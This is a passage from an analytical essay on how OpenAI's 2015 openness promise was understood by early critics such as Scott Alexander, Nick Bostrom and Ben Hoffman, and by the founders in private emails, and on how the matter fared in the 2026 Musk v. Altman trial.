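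The public reaction had been friendlier. On launch day, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the control problem, welcomed OpenAI with excitement and optimism in *OpenAI and other news* (2015). But in 2021 the post's author added a note recalling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" and admitting that only the optimism had gone into the post. This is only one case, but it suggests that the published criticism may understate how many people had doubts at the time.

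### Whether good AIs could stop bad ones

Hoffman also posted his essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, on LessWrong, a forum whose members had discussed the dangers of superintelligence for years. One reader, who ended up torn about openness, agreed that outsiders could find mistakes in a public design and gave other arguments for it. The reader argued that rivals who can see what a laboratory is doing have less reason to suspect a secret breakthrough and try to steal or sabotage it. The reader also argued that if a method of control works only with particular software, competitors may need that software to use it. This last argument counts against Bostrom's advice to share safety techniques while revealing little else.

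Others argued about Altman's claim that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. Gizmodo's *Musk's Plan to Save the World From Dangerous AI* had compared it to the argument that a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. The comparison is a joke, but it points to Altman's omission of the possibility that attacking is much easier than defending, in which case good people can outnumber bad ones and still be unable to protect anybody.

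One LessWrong commenter thought that AI would mainly help defenders, because it is good at prediction and at noticing suspicious activity, and compared it to the trenches of the First World War, where attackers suffered heavy losses. Another replied that a defender has to watch every direction while an attacker needs to choose only one, so countries would rely on the threat of retaliation and the world would fill up with offensive weapons. A third listed many advantages on each side. Attackers can prepare a surprise, for example, but they also need long supply lines. This commenter leaned towards the view that attackers had the overall advantage, but without much confidence.

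The answer probably varies from one technology to another. If an AI finds a flaw in a program, the program's owner can use the same AI to find and repair it. There may be no such remedy for something like Bostrom's engineered microorganism. The openness premise holds only if defenders do well in every case where failure would be catastrophic, and Altman gave no reason to expect that they would.

### A distraction from safety research

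Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's work was not very relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he favoured sharing it, which he said could make the world richer and spread the gains widely. But he objected that OpenAI presented ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence. Donors and talented researchers who became worried about AI might then go to OpenAI instead of groups working directly on the control problem, such as MIRI or Bostrom's institute.

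Others also doubted that OpenAI had chosen the right kind of research. Goertzel, in *OpenAI*, was delighted that someone had put a billion dollars into open-source AI, but noticed that the staff and advisers strongly favoured deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The suspicious blogger listed half a dozen other approaches and doubted that OpenAI could keep up with them all. According to Futurism, Sutskever told the Reddit users that deep learning was the most promising area and that a small team needed people with similar backgrounds. He said OpenAI would work on a better technique if one appeared.

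Sutskever's choice turned out well, because deep learning has produced all of today's leading AI models. Hoffman's second possibility therefore looks much less likely now than it did in 2017, and his warning about a race looks more important. But part of the second objection still holds, because a laboratory can do research that is highly relevant to superintelligence and still draw people away from making it safe.

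### Open Philanthropy's grant

Hoffman was writing just after OpenAI received a grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with risks from advanced AI. In March, Open Philanthropy (2017) had explained why it recommended $30 million over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

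The funder wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, advancing the field and employing top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Safety researchers at such a laboratory might get more respect from their colleagues than outsiders would, and Karnofsky could encourage more of their work. The funder thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on safety.

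Hoffman thought this was a poor use of Karnofsky's time as well as the money. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, Bostrom's institute and two other safety organisations combined. He feared that such groups would find it harder to raise funds. That October, however, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a recommended grant of $3.75 million to MIRI over three years. This was an eighth of OpenAI's grant, but it shows that the funder had not abandoned other approaches.

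Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI also raised a question of favouritism. The funder disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Sarah Constantin commented under Hoffman's post that the grant looked like nepotism from the outside. She also complained that the funder had not compared OpenAI with other groups working on safety, and that outsiders couldn't judge influence exercised in private. Another commenter replied that OpenAI's main competitors were companies or governments, which could not accept donations.

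Constantin's last point has proved hard to answer. *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a later forum discussion, says that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but acknowledges that it is hard to establish what difference a board member made. It also rejects the idea that OpenAI needed the grant to exist. If that is true, it is harder to blame the funder for the race that Hoffman feared.

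Open Philanthropy, the funder, agreed with the critics on openness more than with OpenAI's launch statements. It said it had disagreed with the original emphasis on distributing AI broadly, and it listed Alexander's post among its sources. It wrote that broad distribution might reduce the risks, but so might keeping some major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. It added that OpenAI's more recent statements were consistent with this caution. It no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, but would not be surprised if some arose later.

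## How did OpenAI's founders answer the critics?

Alexander had hoped that OpenAI's founders had a private way of deciding what to hold back, and Hoffman complained that people close to OpenAI said one thing in public and another in private. Emails released later suggest that both were partly right. The founders had been discussing limits on sharing since June 2015, and three weeks after the launch they privately accepted much of Alexander's argument. They also became more cautious in public, but left out some of what they had told one another.

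### The second key

In his first detailed plan for the laboratory, emailed to Musk in June 2015, Altman already assumed that some work would stay private. He wanted an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious how to do that, five people would decide. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

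In October, Altman proposed a more formal safeguard. In an email described in the journalist Hayden Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he suggested a Safety Board that would act as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, apparently meaning that a release would also need the board's approval. Altman and Musk would be the first two members, and might add three more over the following year. Musk answered that governance was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that turned out to be going in the wrong direction. According to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, Altman assured him that he was "very focused on getting this right".

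Under the bylaw Altman proposed on 20 November, the main board would do this job. He also wanted to mention the rule in researchers' employment contracts, which would have made it harder for an employee to publish something dangerous without permission. The board would start with Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. In his reply, Musk wrote about other matters. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator and thought that paying researchers partly in Y Combinator stock would confuse their incentives.

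A rule like this would have answered part of Alexander's complaint, since it would have let OpenAI withhold a finished design from Dr. Amoral. But it would have been a weak check, because Altman and Musk were founding the laboratory and would also decide whether its work was too dangerous to release. The two outsiders might have helped, although the founders would have chosen them. The rule would also have depended on somebody recognising the danger before publication, which is hard with basic research.

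The founders' public enthusiasm for sharing may still have been sincere. That November, Musk privately suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind", to convey that its digital intelligence would be freely available to all. He contrasted this with what he saw as DeepMind's wish to rule everyone. The founders seem to have believed that AI should be available to everybody and that someone should be able to stop a dangerous release. Those beliefs are compatible if dangerous releases are rare. But when Levy asked Altman about superhuman AI, Altman talked only about sharing.

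### An email from DeepMind

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, emailed Musk about the interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had praised open-source AI. He wrote that open-source AI was not "some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He said there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was very dangerous and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's post for "some of the more obvious points", mentioned other important considerations without naming them, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the trial documents.

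Musk was unlikely to welcome advice from Hassabis. Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* reports Brockman's testimony that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner on AI was whether Hassabis was evil. Hassabis also had something to lose from OpenAI's plan, because DeepMind was ahead and freely available research would help other laboratories catch up. But he was relying on an argument by Alexander, a psychiatrist with no laboratory to protect, and the fact that it reached Musk through a rival did not weaken it.

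Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever within minutes, and Sutskever replied within the hour, in three sentences. He began by accurately summarizing Alexander's argument that if AI went through a hard takeoff, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware to build unsafe AI.

He then said that OpenAI should become less open as powerful AI came nearer. He explained that the founders used "Open" to mean that everybody would share the benefits once such an AI existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

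Five minutes later, Musk replied "Yup".

The public first saw this exchange in March 2024, when OpenAI published it in response to Musk's earlier lawsuit and hid the sender's name. The name appears in the 2026 trial documents. OpenAI quoted Sutskever in the main text of its post to show that Musk had understood that OpenAI's mission did not require it to open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The quotation stops just before the remark about recruitment, so anyone who read only the main text would have missed Sutskever's reason for sharing in the meantime, although OpenAI included the remark in the released email.

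Musk evidently did not object to becoming less open, but his one-word reply doesn't show how carefully he had thought about it, or whether he had a particular date or degree of secrecy in mind.

### What Sutskever conceded

Sutskever accepted that sharing everything would be dangerous if Alexander's two conditions held, and he proposed that OpenAI stop sharing everything before then. Hassabis had asked for counter-arguments, but Sutskever didn't offer any. He didn't argue that a hard takeoff was unlikely or that safe AI might be no harder to build than unsafe AI, and he didn't repeat Altman's claim that many good AIs would stop the bad ones.

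This plan to open early and close late is much the same as one Bostrom analysed a few months later. It is poorly suited to the hard takeoff Sutskever was answering, because a laboratory might not notice in time that it should close. It works best in a slow takeoff, where Alexander objected least to sharing. OpenAI could have protected itself against a fast takeoff by closing many years early, but then it would have given up openness while Sutskever wanted it for hiring.

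Another of Sutskever's emails helps to explain why he was comfortable with sharing for the time being. On 19 February 2016, Musk complained that AI researchers were taking surprisingly long to work out how machines could form concepts. Sutskever replied that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems. Machines also needed to learn from data without human labels, apply what they had learned in one task to another, and keep learning over time. Researchers were also "doing pretty badly with language". He thought nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. Computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell, and he thought big computer clusters mattered less than ideas.

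If he was right, the dangerous stage was still far off and publishing in 2016 did little harm. But if progress depended on new ideas, the last few would be extremely valuable to a careless developer who already had the machines. His view therefore supports both his own willingness to publish in the early stages and Alexander's warning about the final one.

The remark about recruitment is less cynical than it may sound, because OpenAI was competing for researchers with companies that paid far more. On 21 February, Brockman told Musk that new employees would get a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, or stock of equivalent value, while one researcher OpenAI was trying to hire was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. Facebook's AI laboratory had also made Zaremba a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI needed other ways to attract researchers, and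 the freedom to publish was a good one.

Still, the need to recruit doesn't show that sharing makes the world safer, and it would stop being a reason to share once OpenAI could hire people easily without sharing.

### What OpenAI told Reddit

OpenAI's researchers took questions from the public on Reddit's machine-learning forum a week after Sutskever's email. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* dates the session to 9 January 2016.

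The ethics committee that Sutskever described there consisted of Musk and Altman, who were also the first members Altman had proposed for his Safety Board. The committee may have been that board under another name, but Sutskever did not mention a power to block releases in the answers that Futurism published.

He put more weight on the organisation's purpose. He said OpenAI would keep reconsidering how best to benefit humanity, which for now meant publishing papers and releasing code. If it discovered something that made it easy "to build something malicious", it would be "extremely thoughtful about how to distribute the result". He defined "Open" almost as he had for Musk, as the wish that everyone benefit as much as possible from the fruits of AI.

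Sutskever also said more about the control problem than Altman had told Levy. He asked readers to imagine a capable robot whose reward function, which scores its actions, was itself a large neural network, and said it might be difficult to predict what the robot would try to do. He thought researchers would have to solve this problem at some point on the way to very capable AI, and he hoped they would discuss it even if it seemed decades away. This is a better answer than Altman's proposal to have more AIs, because Sutskever recognised that a well-meaning owner might be unable to direct even one of them.

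Another user raised almost exactly the critics' concern, that too much openness might turn out to be bad, and asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety conflicted. Brockman replied that only the mission of benefiting humanity was fixed and that "everything else is a tactic". He said that being "quite open" did the most good at present, but that OpenAI would put safety first if the conflict were irreconcilable.

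He also gave an exception unrelated to safety. OpenAI might write proprietary code for a company if an important collaboration required it, but only very rarely and only if people outside that company would benefit exceptionally. He promised that OpenAI would be open about any changes in its approach, "unless doing so seems itself unsafe!"

The same user had asked how well OpenAI's culture would recognise signs of danger. Brockman didn't suggest what those signs might be or who would look for them. A promise to put safety first doesn't address Alexander's worry that a laboratory might publish the crucial result before it knew that safety was at stake.

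### What the public was not told

Brockman revised the public position again in March 2016, when he sent Musk his draft answers for a Wired fact-checker. Asked whether OpenAI was giving away "ALL of its research", he wrote that this seemed the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He added that OpenAI would in every case give away "all the benefits" of its research. Musk approved the answers, replying "Sounds good".

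| | Sutskever's private email, 2 January | Reddit answers, 9 January | Brockman's draft for Wired, 21 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| What everyone would get | The benefits of AI once it exists | The benefits of AI, as far as possible | All the benefits of OpenAI's research |
| Whether OpenAI would share less | Yes, as it got closer to building AI | Perhaps, if it found something dangerous | Perhaps, in the longer term |
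| What it might withhold | The science | A dangerous result or, rarely, code for a company | A dangerous technology, at least at first |
| Why it was sharing now | To recruit researchers | To do the most good | To do the most good |

The founders were fairly consistent about the meaning of "Open". On Reddit and in the draft for Wired, they also admitted that they might not share everything. A close reader of Brockman's Reddit answer would have known that openness was a tactic that OpenAI could drop. Altman had made something close to an absolute promise to Levy, but his colleagues qualified it within a month. It would therefore be unfair to say that the founders made an absolute promise in public and secretly planned to break it.

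But in public they described secrecy as an exception, for a discovery that might never come. In his private email, Sutskever treated it as normal and expected OpenAI to share less as its work succeeded. He also accepted withholding "the science", which covered far more than a single dangerous result. They didn't tell readers on Reddit that recruitment was one reason for OpenAI's openness at the time, or that the head of the leading AI laboratory had called the approach dangerous a week earlier.

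The researchers OpenAI was trying to hire had the most reason to want this information. Some were considering large pay cuts, and the founders hoped openness would help persuade them. In November 2015, Brockman had told Musk that the launch post should above all appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". A researcher who joined to publish might have chosen differently after hearing that the research director expected publication to decline.

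Brockman had received Sutskever's email the week before he promised on Reddit to announce changes in approach. One could argue in his defense that OpenAI expected to change its approach but had not yet done so. It was still giving work away, and in April 2016 it released OpenAI Gym, a free collection of simulated tasks for testing programs that learn by trial and error. Few people could have thought Gym dangerous, so the founders' private reservations had not yet affected what they shared.

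Outsiders still had the stronger version of the promise in mind. In March, the Wired fact-checker was asking whether OpenAI gave everything away. Digitpatrox also describes a message from around mid-2016 in which Brockman told Musk that Google's "policy people" wanted to talk. They feared OpenAI would persuade the public that it was wrong to keep any AI closed-source. Google seems to have taken OpenAI's public case for openness more seriously than OpenAI's leaders did in private.

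By March 2017, a careful outsider could have noticed the change on Open Philanthropy's page explaining its grant, which described OpenAI's newer statements as more cautious. OpenAI's staff had reviewed the page before publication and could have disputed this description. But few readers of Levy's interview were likely to look there for a correction.

### What was left of the openness premise

The founders' later answers are easier to defend than Altman's promise to Levy, because sharing the benefits of a superintelligence doesn't require giving the finished system to Dr. Amoral. But these answers weaken the argument for openness, which relied on many people having AIs strong enough to check one another.

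If OpenAI stopped sharing its science as it approached superintelligence, it would weaken outside checks on its power just when they mattered most. People might still receive cheaper medicine or a share of the profits, but neither would help them restrain the laboratory. Letting everyone use the finished AI without revealing how it worked would spread some of the power, but OpenAI could still cut people off or keep a better version for itself. A small group would then control the strongest AI, which the founders had set out to prevent.

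Musk kept describing OpenAI as the remedy for this. In April 2016, the office of New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears about AI hysterical. Musk replied through an aide that it was wise to ensure that AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI. Three months earlier, he had agreed that OpenAI would become less open, and he didn't explain how AI's power would stay distributed once it did.

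In July 2017, according to Field, he also told Sutskever and Brockman that China would do whatever it took to obtain what they developed, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed. He outlined a future in which OpenAI would remain a non-profit until the end of the year, add a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018, and become a government project at a date he marked with question marks. The worry about China resembles Alexander's fear of Dr. Amoral, with a country in place of a person. It also calls for more than a decision not to publish, because a laboratory that expects a government to steal its work has to guard it.

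That September the founders argued about concentrated power more directly than they ever had in public. During negotiations over the for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They pointed out that he had insisted on being chief executive even though he said he didn't want such control, and they feared he would change his mind once OpenAI was close to succeeding. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and argued that it therefore made no sense to build a company in which Musk could.

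This comes much closer to answering the critics than the promise to share benefits does. Hibbard had asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good, and Brockman and Sutskever were now asking the same about their own co-chair. They wanted a structure that would be safe even if he proved less trustworthy than he intended. But they debated it in private, out of view of the people who would have to live with the result.

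In January 2018, another founding member, Andrej Karpathy, objected to openness for a reason unrelated to superintelligence. He had left OpenAI for Tesla the previous year, and Musk forwarded him a discussion about how far OpenAI was behind Google. Karpathy replied that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept doing its research in the open, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free, since Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale. The difference in resources was large. According to Timelines Wiki, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, while DeepMind's total expenses were $442 million.

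Karpathy was worried about Google winning, while Alexander had been more concerned that the winner would be careless, but both thought that a small laboratory helps its rivals when it publishes everything. Musk and Altman had told Levy that sharing was a way to stop a few people from dominating AI. Karpathy was warning that it might strengthen Google, the company the founders most wanted to restrain.

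## What do the critiques show about how the promise was understood?

The early critics recorded what they thought OpenAI was promising while the promise was new. Altman told Steven Levy that everyone would get whatever OpenAI developed. Three weeks later, Sutskever told Musk that everyone would get the benefits but that OpenAI did not need to share the science. In 2024 Musk sued his former partners, claiming among other things that they had broken a commitment to be open source. By the time a jury heard the founders' rival accounts, ten years had passed and both sides had billions of dollars at stake.

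Each critique is direct evidence of what an informed reader took the promise to mean. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI said or was obliged to do. OpenAI's own posts and interviews are the best source for what it said, so a critic's quotations help only if the original has since changed or vanished. OpenAI's obligations depend on its legal documents and its dealings with donors, not on what outsiders expected.

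### How the main observers read it

| Observer and date | What "open" covered | Whether it was permanent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Lawrence, 14 December 2015 | Papers and code, but not data | No clear view | OpenAI's announcement |
| Patrick Lin, 15 December 2015 | Shared benefits | No clear view | OpenAI's stated aims |
| Scott Alexander, 17 December 2015 | All findings, up to a finished superintelligence | Apparently, though he hoped OpenAI would hold some results back | Levy's interview and the launch post |
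| The author of *will openai inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve*, 26 December 2015 | Cutting-edge research, available to anyone | No clear view | News of the launch |
| Demis Hassabis, 2 January 2016, in private | Open-source AI | No clear view | The founders' interviews and Alexander's post |
| Nick Bostrom, 2016 and 2017 | Code, platforms, algorithms and ideas | A laboratory could reverse it | Levy's interview |
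| Krakovna, August 2016 | Papers, data and code, each judged separately | No clear view | The announcement, Alexander and Bostrom |
| Open Philanthropy, March 2017 | Broad distribution of AI | No, OpenAI already sounded more cautious | OpenAI's statements and Alexander's post |
| Ben Hoffman, 2017 | Published research | Doubtful, since he had heard conflicting assurances | Alexander, Bostrom and people close to OpenAI |

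People who relied on the announcement thought OpenAI had promised less than people who relied on the interview did. Lawrence expected papers and code, which is roughly what the announcement encouraged researchers to publish. On launch day, The Verge similarly described "a nonprofit venture devoted to open-source research", as quoted by the claim-checking site Lenz. Lin, whose comments the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) also posted, asked about OpenAI's phrases on benefiting humanity.

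Alexander wrote about giving away a finished superintelligence because Levy had asked Altman about superhuman AI and Altman had promised to share it. Each of these readers reported his source fairly accurately, and they disagreed mainly because the founders had said different things in different places.

Few of the critics considered how long the openness would last. Alexander's reading implies that it would be permanent, since a laboratory that gives away its superintelligence has little left to withhold. But the hope he expresses at the end of his Slate Star Codex post suggests he wasn't certain Altman's answer was final. By 2017, when Open Philanthropy and Hoffman were writing, OpenAI or people close to it had begun to sound more careful.

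Bostrom defines openness broadly in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, but he chose that definition for his own analysis and did not present it as a summary of OpenAI's promise. The paper contains only two things about OpenAI itself, a remark that openness is "explicitly built into its brand identity" and Musk's explanation of why he wanted many people to have AI. It is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had a reputation for openness, but not that OpenAI had promised to release all its code. The table leaves out Bill Hibbard for a similar reason. In his reply to Alexander, Hibbard was defending open-source AI in general, not interpreting what OpenAI had said.

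### How far to trust the critics

Alexander and Bostrom both quote Levy's interview, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Alexander used the exchange about superhuman AI, and Bostrom used Musk's line about the best defence against misuse. Suppose there was a 30% chance that Altman or Musk spoke more loosely than he meant to in any one interview. The chance that both critics had picked up a loose statement would be 9% if they had relied on separate interviews, but it could be as high as 30% because they relied on the same one.

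Alexander and Bostrom also shared a theory, so it isn't surprising that they worried about the same thing. Alexander called his race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral "Bostromian" and recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* to his readers. Alexander's post then shaped what other people thought, and four of the later readers in the table drew on it. Much of the strong reading of the promise came from one conversation with a journalist, but by 2017 it must have looked like common knowledge.

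Critics also have a reason to attack the strongest version of a claim. Alexander's story about the Model T bomb works only if somebody hands out complete instructions, and he would have had much less to write about a laboratory that merely encouraged its staff to publish. But he quoted the interview at length, including Musk's admission that the founders had debated the Dr. Evil problem, so readers could judge the promise for themselves. At least one person at OpenAI also shared his reading. In the email that Simon Willison's Weblog quotes, Sutskever assumed that OpenAI would share everything for the time being.

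It was also reasonable for Alexander to take the part about superhuman AI seriously. Josh Achiam, who worked at OpenAI in early 2018, testified in 2026 that he and his colleagues had not known whether an AI that became superintelligent overnight was science fiction, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial. Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, but this recollection does little to help the company's case.

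As a rival, Hassabis had a motive to call openness dangerous, but he had much less reason to misdescribe Musk's promise in an email to Musk, who could have corrected him. In the exchange that followed, neither Musk nor Sutskever suggested that Hassabis had misunderstood what they were offering.

Bostrom thanked Hassabis and DeepMind's other founders for their comments, as well as Paul Christiano, who was working at OpenAI by the time the paper appeared in a journal. Comments from either side might have influenced his view of whether openness was wise, but they could hardly have distorted his account of what OpenAI had promised, since he wrote so little about it.

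Alexander later edited his Slate Star Codex post, which is a more practical problem. The first comment under the post quotes a sentence beginning "Wells' thesis was", which now appears only in the Future of Life Institute's copy, so that copy is the better guide to what he believed in December 2015.

Read with that precaution, the critiques have advantages over what people said in court. Critics published them with dates, where OpenAI could dispute them, and did not know how the laboratory would turn out. By 2026, Musk was seeking well over $100 billion from his opponents in court, and Brockman's share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Nobody writing in 2015 could have adjusted an account of the promise to suit that lawsuit.

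The lawsuit also revealed how one person who wasn't a critic privately understood the promise. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) includes an email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. In March 2018 Altman had told Microsoft about a plan to sell hardware and services for training AI. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had "funded an open effort" to gather talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

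Scott was writing to colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how open OpenAI was supposed to be. His email suggests that an informed person in the industry still saw openness as part of what the donors had paid for. But he was guessing about the donors and had never spoken to Musk. He also didn't explain whether an "open effort" meant publishing research, giving away finished products or something vaguer.

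### What the certificate required

OpenAI came closest to a binding promise of openness in its certificate of incorporation. Neither Alexander nor Bostrom cites the certificate, although it predates both their critiques. Under its third article, the corporation's "specific purpose" is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. According to the next sentence, the technology will benefit the public and OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

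This was arguably a serious commitment. Under the fifth article, OpenAI's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in the third article. If open-sourcing technology is one of those purposes, the directors could not simply spend the donors' money on something else.

The certificate attaches the words "specific purpose" only to the sentence about funding, and the promise to open-source technology is heavily hedged. A board that decided against releasing a model because the release would be dangerous could plausibly claim to have complied. It might even claim this if its reason was commercial, although the words "for the public benefit" would make that harder. The clause does not mention papers, data or superintelligence, and it sets no deadline.

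OpenAI's bylaws also made the clause easy to remove. The directors were the corporation's only members, and the members had the right to vote on any change to the certificate. In 2017 the directors included Musk and Altman. OpenAI later removed the open-source language, apparently in 2022. According to KTVU's summary of the closing arguments, the reason was that open-sourcing would have helped competitors progress faster. Bostrom had identified this weakness in reversible openness.

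OpenAI described its aims differently in its charity registration, which California's attorney general received in August 2017. The founders had written in the launch post that they wanted to distribute AI itself as broadly and evenly as possible, whereas OpenAI now aimed to distribute "AI's benefits" in that way and to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". The new wording is close to what Sutskever had told Musk in private, and closer than the launch post to the kinds of openness Bostrom was willing to consider. OpenAI had put the narrower meaning in an official document, but few readers of Levy's interview would have looked for it there.

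### Musk's claim that OpenAI had to be open source

Musk's main claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property and shows that they intend the recipient to use it for a particular charitable purpose. Musk had given about $38 million, and Fortune (2025) reported that the case would probably depend on whether his dealings with Altman and Brockman had created such a trust.

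In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to stop OpenAI from restructuring while the case continued. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but the existence of a trust "a toss-up".

In January 2026 the judge allowed Musk's claim to go to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes her description of the two terms he contended he had attached to his gifts: "that OpenAI be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit". She thought the evidence was unclear. At that stage a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that wants a trial, so her ruling was not a finding that Musk was right.

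Her account of OpenAI's founding also makes the commitment sound firmer than it was. The court order reproduced by FindLaw quotes the certificate's promise to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit" but omits the certificate's most important qualification, "when applicable".

OpenAI argued that a donor could not sue over such a promise. Until the 1960s, only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, but the courts later allowed people with a special interest to do so. Gonzalez Rogers relied partly on a case about a donor who had endowed a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles. The money was to go to another medical school if the university didn't meet the gift's conditions.

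That case supports Musk's right to sue, but the earlier donor had set out clear terms, while Musk had to piece his together from emails and the certificate. Someone who had merely believed Levy's interview would not have had even this claim. The state might have had one, since the California Attorney General (2025) has primary responsibility for making charities comply with their trusts and articles of incorporation.

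Several facts are evidence against a binding open-source condition on Musk's gifts. He gave much of the money through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose holders can recommend where the money goes but no longer control it. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with Musk. His former chief of staff, Sam Teller, testified that he had never heard of any conditions on the gifts.

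In 2019, OpenAI signed a contract that gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. OpenAI assured Microsoft that the agreement broke no obligation to anybody else. Its leaders probably didn't believe that OpenAI owed Musk open-source software, because giving that assurance would then have been a considerable legal risk.

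### How the 2016 emails looked in court

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity whose mission was "the safe, open development of artificial intelligence". The phrase does not settle what was promised, because "open development" could mean Altman's promise to Levy, the shared benefits Sutskever described, or merely a habit of publishing.

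OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt used the founders' emails to argue that Musk had never insisted on complete openness. According to The Verge's live blog, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, he reminded Musk of his "yup" to the suggestion that OpenAI become less open as AI advanced. Musk sent that reply on 2 January 2016, and OpenAI's charity registration gives 7 January as the date it first received any assets. Because he had agreed to less openness before the money arrived, it is hard to argue that he gave it on the understanding that OpenAI would always share everything.

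But the email could not have affected how the public understood the promise, because it stayed private until 2024. Even if OpenAI could prove that it had not misled Musk, it could still have misled the researchers it was hiring.

Savitt also asked whether Musk had open-sourced the advanced versions of Grok, the AI made by his company, xAI. "No, but it will," Musk replied. Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, argued in her closing that a man who really thought AI had to come from an open-source non-profit would have founded one, whereas Musk had launched xAI as a business. These points damage Musk's credibility, but they show much less about what OpenAI promised in 2015, because OpenAI could have made him a promise even if he was inconsistent about openness himself.

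In his testimony, Altman repeated part of the original case for openness. He told the court that he had helped start OpenAI partly because no single person should control artificial general intelligence, however good that person's intentions. He had given Levy much the same reason in 2015, but his remedy then was to make the AI available to everyone. In court, he used the principle to explain why he had refused to let Musk control a for-profit OpenAI.

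Openness was a minor part of the dispute. OpenAI's response to Musk's allegations, *The truth Elon left out* (2026), covered the company's structure and Musk's wish to control it but did not discuss open source. The jury also heard no debate about whether the critics had been right. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," and instructed them not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity.

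### A verdict on timing

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she accepted it as the court's own and dismissed his claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

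The law sets a deadline for bringing each kind of claim. Musk sued in August 2024, and OpenAI argued that any harm had occurred too long before that. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third.

Musk's own words about openness fit the jury's finding. In September 2020, responding to news that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, he wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". That was about eleven months before the earliest cut-off date. The jurors did not have to explain their reasons, so nobody can tell how much weight they gave the remark.

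The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had promised Musk to be open source or had broken such a promise. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the deadline. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and claimed that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. He did lose on timing, but the jury did not find that anyone had stolen anything. OpenAI also can't fairly treat the verdict as approval of its definition of "open".

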